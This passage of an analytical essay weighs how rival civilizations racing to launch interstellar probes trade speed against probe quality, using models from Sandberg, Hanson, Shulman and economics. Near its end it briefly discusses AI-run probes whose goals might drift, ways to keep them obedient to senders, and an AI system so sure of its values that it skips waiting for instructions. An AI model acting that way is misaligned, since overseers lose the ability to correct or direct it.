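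The comparison with probes is limited because the early firm has the market to itself for a while, whereas a slow probe on its way to a distant galaxy gains nothing before a faster one passes it. Rivals might get closer to the firms' situation by dividing up their targets, with one side taking nearby stars early while the other prepared for distant galaxies.

### Taking nearby stars first

Sandberg worked through a race between two groups to claim targets 200 light years away. The richer group has 80% of the solar system's resources and launches directly at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. The poorer group could reach only 55% of light speed if it launched directly, and would take 361 years. Instead, it spreads to nearby stars, gathers their resources and then launches at a much higher speed towards the distant targets. It arrives after 214 years, 26 years before the richer group.

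The poorer group has to spend at least 7 years gathering resources, or it won't have enough energy to win. If it spends more than 40 years, it can't win, because even light would need another 200 years to reach the destination.

In practice, the window could be much narrower. Sandberg assumes the stars' resources are spread evenly through space, but at 55% of light speed a probe would take almost eight years to reach even the nearest star. Settlers would then need time to start using the resources there. Sandberg and Armstrong had earlier estimated about 40 years for this, which would use up the entire window. Over a distance of 2 million light years, a 40-year delay would hardly matter, and the strategy would look much better.

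Sandberg calls the richer group's choice in this example a major strategic mistake, because the group could have used its faster probes to claim the same nearby stars before launching at the distant ones. If both sides understood this, they would race for the nearby stars, where waiting for faster probes gains little or nothing. They might even launch before the preemption date in the table, because control of those stars would also help decide who got the distant galaxies.

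If rivals need the extra energy, that seriously weakens the case that they would wait, but they may not need it. The probes in Sandberg's example are slow because each fleet would, by his formula, weigh about as much as the solar system. He also calculates that the solar system holds enough mass-energy to send thousands of tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed. Two rivals that each controlled a large part of the solar system could probably reach the speed ceiling without energy from other stars. Nearby stars would matter more to a group that controlled little of the solar system.

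The nearby stars could be worth having for other reasons. A rival that held all of them might be able to obstruct the other side's later launches, or might have so much more industry that it could send better probes everywhere. Either would make this small, early part of the prize more important than its size suggests.

### Racing at the speed ceiling

Once both sides can reach the speed ceiling, neither can make up for a late start. Whether the trip takes 50 years or a billion, a probe that leaves a day earlier arrives a day earlier, and that could be enough to decide who gets the stars.

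Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny lead can be just as decisive in research. In one of their models, two firms seek the same patent, and a firm's chance of success rises with the time it has spent on research. Both would lose money if neither quit. A firm that starts slightly earlier always stays ahead, so its rival gives up at the outset. In another model, the research has two stages, and the firm that is behind can jump ahead by finishing the first stage sooner, so staying in the race may be worthwhile.

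While engines are still improving, the contest is more like the two-stage research, because a side that launches later can still overtake the first. Once probes travel at the speed ceiling, overtaking is impossible, so a player that knows it will arrive a day late has no reason to aim at the same star unless it hopes the first probe will fail.

So the rivals would wait only as long as speeds kept rising by enough to matter. The wait would give them time to improve everything else about their probes, but perhaps not enough. In the example, suppose AI research made the gap to the speed ceiling shrink by a factor of e every year instead of every ten years, while quality improved at the same rate as before. The overtaking date for targets 100,000 light years away would fall from 46 years to 7, which is earlier than the preemption date, so the rivals would be back to launching after 8 years at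 33% quality. For a target a billion light years away, they would launch after 16 years at 55% quality.

A probe's speed might well mature before its instructions do. Engineers can test how fast an engine goes, but they can't find out in a few months what a settlement will do over a million years. The case for waiting is therefore much weaker if most of the remaining work concerns the instructions.

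### Launching more than once

A player can launch both early and late. Bailer-Jones points out that for sails pushed by lasers, most of the construction cost would go into the laser array, and each additional sail would be cheap. These sails would weigh only grams and have no way to stop, so they could not settle a star by themselves. But if colonization probes also used a launcher that stayed at home, a player could send one set at the preemption date and better ones later.

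The early probes would be insurance in case progress stalled. In a passage from the 2006 paper reproduced on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, Kennedy argues that travellers should time their departure by the growth rate they know, not delay it in the hope of a sudden breakthrough. Rivals make waiting more dangerous, because if progress stalled, the player that launched early would keep its lead.

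Early probes launched as insurance might do little harm at distant targets. If engines improve as expected, later probes will overtake them, and the early ones will reach stars that are already taken. Nearby stars are more of a problem, because the early probes arrive before better ones can overtake them, and a second launch cannot recover a star that the first has spoiled.

Early launches would therefore not prove that rivals had given up on waiting. Both sides might send probes in all directions while keeping most of their resources for later, but this works only if launches use few resources. A player that had to commit most of its resources to one fleet could lose the distant targets by launching before the overtaking date.

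### Probes as lottery tickets

Waiting is least attractive to a group that expects to lose. Below the speed ceiling, a rival with more resources can beat the group to any target they both openly pursue. At the ceiling, the group can match its rival's speed but cannot build as many probes. Sandberg suggests that such a group might launch probes that would probably fail, hoping that one would arrive early or that the rival's probe would be lost on the way. He compares these probes to lottery tickets, with the chance of winning given by the ratio of the two groups' resources.

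Suppose a probe flying slightly faster than is safe would have only a 1% chance of surviving the trip. A group that sent 100 of them to the same star would have a 63% chance of getting at least one there, if their failures were independent. Over twice the distance, each probe's chance of survival would fall to one in 10,000, and the group's chance of success would drop to about 1%. The gamble is therefore reasonable on a short or fairly safe route, but a long and dangerous one would quickly require an impractical number of probes.

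Models of industrial research support the idea that the weaker side would take more risks. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in a race chooses a safe technology and the firm behind chooses a risky one. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, found that patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Both results fit Sandberg's argument that a group with little chance of winning safely has less to lose, though neither model is about spacecraft.

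Sandberg thinks the richer group could take advantage of this by settling the safest targets itself and leaving its rival with the risky ones. But it would also have to allow for a lucky probe getting through, so it might send extra probes or launch sooner than it would like. He notes that such contests make launching first more tempting for both sides.

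## Whether expansion burns what it claims

A race to settle space could continue long after the first launch. Whoever settles a star must decide how much of its resources to keep and how much to use for sending probes further. Rivals heading for the next star give every settler a reason to use more, and in the worst case settlers would use up most of the resources they were racing to claim. This loss would add to any damage from launching poor probes early, and better preparation at home would not prevent it.

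The best-known argument for this outcome is Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, so he used an economic model to work out what a long wave of colonization would leave behind. In a mailing-list message, *Burning Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1999), he wrote that the journal Icarus had asked for a revised version, but the paper apparently remains unpublished.

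### Hanson's wildfire

In the model, space is a desert with occasional oases, such as stars. A colony starts as a seed at an oasis, uses the resources there to grow, and sends out seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. Technology has stopped improving. Colonists have different values, or their values change over time, and each colony is free to act on its own.

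Suppose some colonists at the front stop to build monuments. Others don't, and they reach the next oases first. After enough generations, the only colonists left at the front are those whose ancestors traveled at the highest average speed they could sustain. Hanson doesn't need to assume that most colonists care about speed, only that a few do and that the process lasts long enough.

If a colony stays at its oasis for a time s and then sends seeds a distance x, the number it can expect to deliver is

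G = R(s) / (C × A(x)).

R(s) is what the colony has built up by then, minus the cost of its launch equipment. C is the cost of one seed, and A(x) is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip. C and A also depend on the seeds' speed and on their hardness, Hanson's term for how well they resist dust and radiation.

If seeds fly at speed v, a generation lasts T = s + x/v, so the colonists' average speed is x/T. The leading edge moves at the highest average speed for which G is at least 1. If G were above 1 at that speed, some colonists could move faster by accepting fewer descendants, and they would pull ahead. G therefore equals 1 at the leading edge, which means that on average only one of a colony's seeds founds a new colony, however many it launches.

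Colonists who have fallen behind must also allow for the chance that someone has already taken the oasis. For them, Hanson sets the value of a landing at

U(now) = G × Q × U(next),

where Q is the chance of finding the next oasis empty and U(next) is the value of landing there. Colonists choose their stay, distance, speed and hardness to make the right-hand side as large as possible. A second equation counts colonies. The rate of new landings at the destination is the rate at the origin times G × Q, with a correction for colonists spreading out as the wave grows. A computer could work out the whole wave from these two equations, though Hanson derived almost all his results from the first.

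At the leading edge, the best length of stay satisfies

s × (growth rate at launch) = x × (loss rate at landing),

with growth measured as a proportion per year and losses as a proportion per light year. If every light year is equally dangerous, this becomes a simple rule: leave when the colony's growth rate has fallen to its average since landing. Colonists therefore don't launch while growth is still speeding up.

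Hanson tentatively applies this to the first launch, suggesting that colonists who mainly wanted descendants at the frontier would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here began to slow. This would be a reason to delay even if engines had stopped improving. However, he notes that the start of the process needs a separate analysis that accounts for changing technology and some aversion to risk.

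In this model, a seed twice as hard faces half the danger in every light year. If only one seed in a trillion would survive a trip, doubling the hardness would raise the chance to one in a million, so colonists would spend up to a million times as many resources on the harder seed.

Behind the leading edge, each generation waits longer before launching and falls further back. As empty oases become scarce, colonists try poorer ones, but they won't accept growth below a certain rate. If launching seeds slows growth at home, anyone left behind wants to leave as soon as possible. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks standing. He expects that long after the wave has passed, the region will be quiet, with few colonists, a lot of slow-growing resources and an occasional untouched oasis.

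### How much would burn

Despite the paper's title, Hanson never estimates what fraction of the resources would be lost. His equations are consistent with almost any fraction, as an example with invented numbers shows.

In one example, a star has enough material for a trillion seeds, and a new colony needs ten years to set up. Its equipment then starts at one seed's worth and doubles every three months. If the equipment can keep doubling at this rate until the material runs out, the colony should stay until then, so it leaves after 20 years, having burned everything.

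Suppose the growth rate starts at the same level but falls by a factor of e every ten years. The colony could still turn the whole star into a trillion seeds if it waited long enough. But by the rule above, it should leave after about 21 years, when it has used only 0.015% of the material. The colony in the previous example stays for almost the same time but burns over 6,000 times as much.

The 0.015% covers only the first launch. Stragglers chasing the frontier would use more, and Hanson allows for later, slower waves of colonists who could live on what the first wave left unused. If such a wave moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover less than half the volume, but whatever the first wave left would still be available to someone.

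Hanson himself suggests that catching most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, may take too long to interest colonists at the frontier, which is a reason to think that most of the star would survive. The Sun turns about four million tonnes of matter into light every second, but a colony that caught all of this light for a thousand years would have used less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's mass. Frontier colonists could burn a large part of a star only if they had a much faster way to take it apart.

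Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) also questions whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly, and calls it "pretty unclear how significant this waste would be". In the worst case, it adds, the race could use up much of the possible value and favour "locust" values, those of settlers who want only to acquire and consume.

### Racing first and using the stars later

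Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, replied to Hanson in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then turn their resources to making people happy.

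A self-replicating probe already needs to carry maps of the sky, a huge library of technical information and an AI to run it. Shulman suggested that instructions for what to do after the race might increase this data by only a billionth. Since data would be a small part of the probe's mass, he put the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts. The instructions could tell the probe to obey later messages from home, so its senders would not have to decide everything before launch.

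A hundredth of a light year is about four days' travel at close to light speed. If both sides aimed at the same star and chance didn't affect their arrival times, the Locusts would always win it. Shulman expected chance factors, such as collisions and differences in the distance between stars, to matter far more. If chance typically shifted the gap between arrivals by ten years, a four-day delay would reduce the Eudaimonians' chance of winning a star from 50% to about 49.96%. They could also offset the delay by launching four days earlier.

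Over an unlimited distance, even this tiny handicap would let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind. But cosmic expansion limits the reachable universe to some billions of light years, so the race ends long before the gap can grow that large.

Hanson's selection effect also requires values to vary. Living things vary because they copy their genes imperfectly, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors. Shulman therefore expected the Eudaimonians' goals to survive copying far better than animal traits do.

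Shulman accepted that colonizers would burn some of what they claimed. Locusts left behind the frontier might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a tiny chance of catching up, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes that could send the leaders slightly better advice. The Eudaimonians would copy any of these projects that made a noticeable difference to speed, since more territory would mean more happy lives later. But as the universe filled up, there would be less left to win. They would have no reason to burn the last stars they settled, and they could cut back well before that. Shulman thought that if the two sides split the universe evenly without waste, the result could be half as good as having the Eudaimonians take it all.

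Hanson largely agreed, replying that settlers who held a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large part of whatever remained unburned, provided they competed as hard as everyone else until they were too far behind to affect the race. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

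Hanson also pointed him to *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, where Hanson had already considered colonists who sometimes leave a few people or machines behind when they launch. This takes very few resources, so selection works against it only weakly. Those left behind can develop the oasis and then settle empty ones nearby, so a region that would otherwise have been dead soon becomes full of activity. Newcomers can't easily take it from them, because conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth.

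This would greatly reduce the waste, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone used the resources well. Shulman's settlers decide in advance what they will do when the race is over, while Hanson's settlers get their stars because an ancestor happened to leave something behind, and Hanson thinks their habits could be fairly arbitrary.

If the initial frontier determines who gets the rest, civilizations have another reason to launch early. Even one with excellent long-term plans would need to be among the first to leave.

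### What extra speed costs

Sandberg used physics to work out how much space a civilization would have to harvest to power its probes. For a fixed number of probes of a given mass, the volume grows in proportion to the energy each probe needs, so the radius grows only as the cube root of that energy. Giving each probe 100 million times the energy it needs for 87% of light speed would require harvesting a region 464 times as wide.

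The solar system could power the slower fleet. Even if the slower fleet used everything in the solar system, the faster one would need only about 100 million such systems, and Sandberg estimates that about 10²² stars are within reach. He chose the higher energy as an extreme case. At the faster fleet's speed, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start to turn into particles of matter and antimatter when it hit a probe. Heat or dust would almost certainly destroy a probe long before it reached that speed.

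His comparison uses the same probe mass at every speed, but a faster probe needs more fuel to brake. We can estimate the total matter needed to deliver a one-kilogram payload using his formula for a perfect photon rocket. At 99.5% of light speed, it takes about 200 kilograms, including the energy for launch. At the extreme speed, it takes about 20 trillion tonnes, which is still only one part in 100 trillion of the Sun's mass.

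Speed alone is therefore unlikely to burn much of the universe. Settlers would also have to send enormous numbers of probes, which Sandberg thinks would make sense only if the route were so dangerous that nearly every probe failed, or if rivals were already travelling at the maximum speed and each extra probe gave them another chance to win. Hanson's colonies are in the first situation, since almost all their seeds die on the way.

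A rival can still make extra speed attractive even when it adds little to the total volume within reach. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about three and a half times the energy, before allowing for braking, and increases that volume by less than 3%. But a probe bound for a galaxy a billion light years away arrives about nine million years sooner. A civilization with a rival could lose the galaxy by sending the slower probe, which gives it a reason to use the extra energy that a lone civilization might not have.

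### Spending before the universe cools

Sandberg concluded that expansion itself need not waste significant resources. But he warned that settlers spread over great distances would lose the ability to enforce agreements, and that bad rules at the start could then cause major waste. In particular, using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰.

This number comes from Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. A computer must sometimes erase information, if only to correct errors, and erasing one bit requires energy of at least

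E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. It will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, until it is roughly 10³⁰ times colder. If computers release their waste heat into this radiation, a store of energy could pay for 10³⁰ times as many erasures then as now. A civilization that cared about the total amount of thinking or experience would do best to claim its matter and wait.

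If this were right, settlers in a race could lose nearly everything without burning much fuel to expand, just by using their stars now for fear of losing them later. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilization can coordinate well and hold its territory while it waits, but a race threatens both.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, rejected the factor. They pointed out that a computer doesn't have to release its waste heat into the background radiation. The universe is full of hot and cold objects, and an engine running between a hot one and a cold one can power the erasures and put the waste heat into the cold one. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects are from sharing one temperature, not on when it erases them.

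According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting benefits a civilization only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference. They think the cooling of space gives a civilization an extra reason to seize as much matter as it can, even cold and inert matter, because it could use this matter to build containers that trap some of today's warmer radiation.

The objection seems strong, because Sandberg and colleagues also accept that something other than energy could be used for erasures if settlers found it in nature. If Bennett and colleagues are right, settlers who used their stars early would lose little, and 10³⁰ is not a fair estimate of what a race would waste. The waste would be roughly the share of resources they burned in the race.

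### What would settle the question

Hanson gives his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. He presents this as a good result for a forecast a million years ahead, but it still allows a large chance of other outcomes.

One uncertainty is how many generations of settlers it would take to cross the reachable universe. With hops of 200 light years, it takes 500 generations to cross our galaxy and five million to travel a billion light years. With each generation, values can change again and the fastest colonists can get further ahead. Armstrong and Sandberg's design uses direct flights to other galaxies and might need only two or three generations. Hanson, however, assumes that no seed could reliably and quickly cross a million light years in one trip, which rules out a direct flight to Andromeda.

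Losses multiply with distance, so flights could go from safe to hopeless quite suddenly. Better measurements of dust and gas along the way, and tests of shielding at very high speeds, would show which is more realistic. Direct flights would leave little time for selection, even if settlers had very different values.

Whether claims could be enforced is harder to test. Hanson and Sandberg both expect settled systems to be hard to take and empty ones to go to whoever arrives first. Hanson expects the latter because property rights would be hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of light speed. For settled systems, it would help to calculate the resources needed to attack or defend a star. If attackers had the advantage, Shulman's patient settlers could lose everything they had saved. For empty systems, it would matter whether launchers could build limits into their probes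 and prove to each other that they had done so. Forethought proposes guardian AIs on every probe for this purpose.

Hanson thinks there is a deadline for such controls. While the home economy is still growing or innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once progress slows and enough colonists with different aims are far away, nobody can catch them.

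Copying errors are one thing that might change goals, but they look manageable. Suppose a probe carries 15 copies of a billion-bit set of instructions, each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping, and the probe uses the majority value for each bit. Even if settlers copied the instructions once for every star within reach, the chance of even one wrong bit anywhere would be less than one in ten trillion. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, also sees no fundamental barrier to preventing random mutation.

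But a majority vote can't fix a mistake that every copy shares, or stop settlers from changing their minds on purpose. An AI that learns for a million years might reinterpret its instructions even if the stored text never changes. Developers could test for this by letting systems learn and build successors over many rounds, then checking whether their goals had changed. Finding no change would be encouraging, though the test would cover only a tiny part of the time involved.

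The value of extra speed depends partly on where the rivals start. Olson modelled civilizations that appear at random across the universe and expand until they meet. The share of space that a type of civilization takes depends on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed. A type that expanded one part in a trillion more slowly would therefore take about three parts in a trillion less space. When rivals start this far apart, it would make little sense to burn a galaxy for a slight gain in speed.

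Time spent developing new territory can matter as much as speed. In one of Olson's examples, some civilizations expand at 50% of light speed and take 10 million years to develop what they reach, while others expand at 52% and take 100 million years. The faster type does better if it appears early, but worse if it appears late, when space is already crowded.

Rivals from the same solar system would be aiming at the same stars, so a small difference in speed could determine who reached every one of them first. How much energy they used would depend on whether using more could still give them a useful lead. Once their probes could go no faster, they could use extra energy only to launch more of them, and the benefit would depend on how many failed on the way. Engineers could measure both the top speed and the failure rate with test flights to nearby stars, but the results would take years to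 come back, and a rival might not wait for them.

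## What haste costs in probe quality

A launcher that skipped its test flights might lose probes on the way. Even if the probes arrived, their settlements might break down, or work well but pursue the wrong goals. These failures differ in how much another year of preparation would help, whether the launcher could fix them from home, and whether they make the star unusable for everyone else.

### Survival, copying and goals

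To realize the full value of its target, a probe must survive the trip, build working copies of itself and pursue goals its makers would still endorse after careful reflection. If we score each of these from 0 to 1, probe quality is roughly the product of the scores, so the lowest score limits it. As an invented example, suppose that after t years of development the survival and copying scores are each 1 − e^(−t/10), while the score for goals improves ten times more slowly and is 1 − e^(−t/100). After 50 years, survival and copying are both above 99%, but overall quality is only 39%.

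Engineers can make a probe more likely to survive by testing its engines and shields. A launcher in a hurry can also send more probes, since only one has to arrive.

Copying faults are harder to overcome by launching more probes, because they recur in every generation. Suppose each probe tries to make two copies and then wears out. If each copy has a 45% chance of working, the average probe leaves fewer than one successor, and every line eventually dies out. At 55%, about a third of lines survive, and at 90% almost 99% do. A few more years of work could therefore greatly improve a line's chance of survival. But engineers could watch machines copy themselves on asteroids for many generations before launching any probes, so copying might become reliable fairly quickly.

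Delaying launch improves a probe's goals only if someone uses the time to think about them. No test shows when that thinking is finished, and a government could spend a century becoming more confident in a mistake.

### What a later signal could fix

A radio or laser signal travels at light speed, so it can overtake a probe that no later probe could catch. If a probe flies at 99% of light speed, a message sent up to 16 days after launch will reach the nearest star before the probe does. For a target 100,000 light years away, the launcher has about 1,000 years to send the message. For a target a billion light years away, it has about 10 million years, ignoring cosmic expansion. Faster probes leave less time, so at 99.99% of light speed the launcher has only about 10 years for the target 100,000 light years away.

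The launcher can have much more time if the settlers obey later messages, as Carl Shulman suggested, and do little with the star until they hear from home.

A signal might correct a fault in a probe's copying instructions if the receiver and some of the machinery still work, but it can't help a probe that has hit a grain of dust. It can replace the probe's goals only if the makers built the probe to accept new ones. Before launch, they would still have to ensure that the probe could recognize a genuine message, identify whose orders to follow and still obey after a very long wait. Rivals might forge messages, and a faction at home might seize the transmitter. These are difficult problems, but engineers could at least test parts of the solution, which no one can do for a complete theory of what to do with a galaxy.

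### Letting an idea mature in secret

Economists have studied a similar choice between improving work and being first with it. In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2015) imagine two scientists who each have a breakthrough at a random time and keep it secret. The idea gains value while its owner works on it. Whoever publishes first gets the value the work has reached by then, and the other gets nothing. Each scientist learns of the other's breakthrough only when the other publishes.

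A scientist who waits another month has a better paper if nobody else publishes in that month, and loses everything if somebody does. She should therefore publish when the paper's value is growing, in percentage terms, no faster than the risk of being beaten. If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, and the date of a breakthrough doesn't affect the payoffs, this happens when

L′(m)/L(m) = λ.

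Here m is the time spent on the idea, L(m) is the value of publishing first after that time, and L′(m) is the rate at which that value grows. Bobtcheff and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a race between two equally able scientists has only one equilibrium.

If both scientists knew that they had made their breakthroughs at the same moment, they would publish worthless work immediately rather than risk waiting, as in the most extreme version of Fudenberg and Tirole's race. Secrecy preserves some quality because each scientist knows there may be no rival yet.

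We can apply the rule to probes with invented numbers. Suppose that a side builds its first working replicator and then improves it in secret, so that after m more years its quality is 1 − e^(−m/20). The first side to launch takes everything, and waiting costs almost nothing apart from the risk of being beaten. Quality at launch is then

1/(1 + 20λ).

If breakthroughs come at a rate of 1% a year, each side waits about 36 years and launches at 83% quality. At 5% a year, it waits 14 years and launches at 50%, and at 20% a year it waits four and a half years and launches at 20%. The first bit of competition lowers quality the most. Going from no rival to a rate of 1% lowers it by 17 percentage points, but going from 5% to 6% lowers it by fewer than five.

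Additional rivals have the same effect as more frequent breakthroughs. With a second rival at 5% a year, quality at launch falls from 50% to 33%.

In this model, scientists publish lower-quality work when they get better at discovering ideas, but getting better at developing ideas can raise quality. AI might help probe builders with both. If it made breakthroughs ten times as frequent but left the pace of improvement unchanged, quality in the 5% example would fall from 50% to 9%. If it sped up both tenfold, quality would stay at 50%, and each side would launch after 17 months instead of 14 years.

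Bobtcheff and colleagues also found that scientists wait longer when rewards rise steeply with quality, as they do when only the top journals count. If the value of a settlement rises with the cube of how finished the probe is, a half-finished probe realizes only an eighth of what a perfect one would. At a rate of 5% a year, each side would then wait 28 years instead of 14 and launch a probe that was 75% finished. That probe would still realize only 42% of the possible value, so the longer wait doesn't fully make up for the higher standard.

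### Evidence from protein research

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested a related model on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure objectively for precision and fit to the experimental data. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They combined three of the archive's scores into a measure of quality, and measured speed by the time between the X-ray experiment and the upload.

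They then estimated how big a prize each protein offered by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They counted a race whenever a second team uploaded a structure of the same or a closely similar protein before the first team's structure became public.

Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished work on them two and a half months sooner (the typical time was about 22 months), and the results were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

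Adjusting for the size and complexity of the molecules, which might make sought-after proteins harder to solve, changed the results very little. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had less reason to fear a rival. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins became more promising, but much less steeply. If the difference between the groups is due to competition, competition made scientists finish the most promising proteins over four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

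A survey experiment had similar results. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was probably working on it and others that this was unlikely. The first group expected to submit a paper after 11 months and the second after 17. The first group also planned about 3% fewer quality checks. Researchers in most of the other fields they surveyed gave similar answers.

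These scientists hurried even though the loser of a race still got substantial credit. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports Hill and Stein's finding that second-place papers receive 21% fewer citations. If we treat the citations to both papers as the prize, the first team gets about 56%. The first to launch a probe could get a much larger share, which would put rival launchers under more pressure to hurry.

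Hill and Stein's model predicts that important projects suffer most because they attract more competitors, but this probably does not apply to probe launches. In a launch race between two fixed rivals, doubling the value of the stars doubles the payoffs of both leader and follower, so the launch date stays the same. More valuable galaxies would get worse probes only if they drew in more launchers. The study also covers faults that software can measure within hours of an upload, and nobody has a comparable score for a probe's goals.

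Hill and Stein also found that other teams often solved the same proteins again, eventually making up about 75% of the quality lost to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and the best version 4.1 years. This repeat work was expensive because a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. They estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on it since 1971. In the long run, then, racing harmed this field more through lost time and money than through lower quality. Whether the same would be true of probes depends on whether anyone could redo a failed settlement.

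### When the better latecomer earns more

The follower's prospects also decide the outcome in Dutta and colleagues' model, in which two firms may race to enter a market, or one may enter later with a better product. Leading pays less than following at first, and the two payoffs cross at most once.

If the leader's and follower's payoff curves cross before the leader's preferred date, the firms race, producing a preemption equilibrium. If the curves cross later, the result is what Dutta and colleagues call a maturation equilibrium, in which the second firm earns more.

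This patient outcome, the maturation equilibrium, can be hard to reach. By the formulas in their example with varied customers, it appears only if the least keen customer values quality less than about 3% as much as the keenest does. If customers are more alike, the firms race.

A probe launcher has no customers, so a follower would have to gain from its better probes in some other way, such as by taking over stars where the leader's probes had failed.

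### If the follower can take over failed claims

In the original launch example, a bad probe permanently spoils the leader's claim. If probe quality is instead the chance that a claim succeeds, and a failed probe leaves its star unclaimed, the follower launches later with mature probes and takes the stars the leader failed to claim as well as its own share.

The leader still gets s·q. The follower now gets 1 − s from its own share and s(1 − q) from the leader's failures, which adds up to 1 − s·q. Leading becomes as good as following when

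s·q = 1/2.

| First-mover share (s) | First launch if failed claims are lost | First launch if the follower takes them over | Probe quality in the takeover case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 22 years | 36 years | 83% |
| 0.75 | 8 years | 22 years | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2.4 years | 16 years | 56% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 years | 14 years | 51% |

Each rival gets half the total value in every row, so together they lose nothing. But when failures were permanent, a first-mover share of 90% made them lose 80% of the stars' value. Even if the leader could claim every star, it would not launch below 50% quality, because a worse probe would leave most of the value to the follower.

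Partial recovery also reduces the loss a lot. If the follower can recover only half the value of each failed claim and the first-mover share is 90%, the leader launches at about 10 years with 41% quality, and the loss falls from 80% to 27%. The loss is smaller because the follower recovers some of what the leader wastes and because the leader wastes less by launching later.

The leader might also send better probes to the stars where it had failed. If the two sides split the failed claims equally, those claims no longer affect the choice between leading and following, and the first launch goes back to 2.4 years, at only 11% quality. Even with this early launch, the two sides lose only what they spent on some bad probes, because mature probes eventually settle every star.

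Redoing a settlement would take time, as redoing work does in protein research, but the delay would matter much less. Drug developers may need a better protein structure this year, while little would be lost if a galaxy stayed empty for another thousand years. The follower would have trouble finding out which claims had failed, since news from a star 100,000 light years away takes 100,000 years to arrive. If probes took few enough resources, it could send them to every target anyway and accept that many would arrive at stars already in use.

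The harm from launching too early depends largely on whether a bad probe makes its target unusable for later ones. A probe that breaks up on the way leaves the star free. One that copies itself badly might die out, or it might fill the system with defective machines. The worst case is a working probe with the wrong goals, because it can build industry and defend its star against anyone who comes later, including its makers. If goals are also the slowest part of a probe to improve, a rushed launch would tend to produce this kind of failure, which nobody can undo.

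### Launching with unexamined values

Some people who think about the long-term future expect engineers to finish fast probes well before anyone works out what the probes should do. Each extra year of reflection would then mean losing territory to rivals, so groups would launch with values they might have rejected after more thought. A race would also use up computing power that could have gone into that reflection. People who care most about choosing the right values would be at a disadvantage against people who were always sure of their own.

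A few actors would rather lose the race than launch rushed probes. If only a very narrow range of futures comes close to the best one, a single probe with well-examined values could do more good than a trillion rushed ones, and it would make sense to give up most of the cosmos to use the rest well.

We can put this as a calculation. Let w be the value of a star settled with hurried values, as a fraction of what it would be worth with examined ones. A side that leads gets s·w, and a side that waits gets 1 − s, so waiting is better when

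w < (1 − s)/s.

If the leader gets 99% of the stars, waiting is justified only if w, the fraction of the possible value that hurried values would realize, is below about 0.01. Nobody knows how to measure w, and reasonable guesses run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. This uncertainty favours launching, because a launcher would have to be almost certain that w was close to zero to wait on these grounds. Someone who gave even odds to w being 0.9 or 0 would have an average of 0.45, far above the threshold.

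But the calculation counts the rival's stars as worth nothing. If neither side has examined its values, the rival's may be only slightly worse than one's own. Suppose a side's hurried values achieve 5% of what it would want after reflection, and the rival's achieve 4.5% by the same standard. Leading gives the side 99% of the stars at 5%, which is worth 0.0495. Waiting gives it 1% at full value and leaves the rest to the rival at 4.5%, which is worth about 0.0546 in total, so waiting is better. This advantage would shrink if the rival, left with 1% of the stars, would also reflect and use them well.

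The main reply to the worry about hurried values is that a side that waits may not lose much. If probes are still getting faster, one launched a few years later can arrive first and carry better values. This stops being true once probes reach the speed ceiling, which is when the pessimists expect the trouble to begin. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether engines or values will mature first. AI could speed up moral and political reflection as well as engineering, but people might not agree on which values are better.

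A launcher could also avoid the choice by sending fast probes with orders to hold their stars and wait for instructions. This seems the most promising answer if engineers can make the probes reliably obedient. However, it would give enormous power to whoever controlled the transmitter, and a government or AI system that was already sure of its values would see no reason to make its probes wait.

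## What rivals know about each other and how unequal they are

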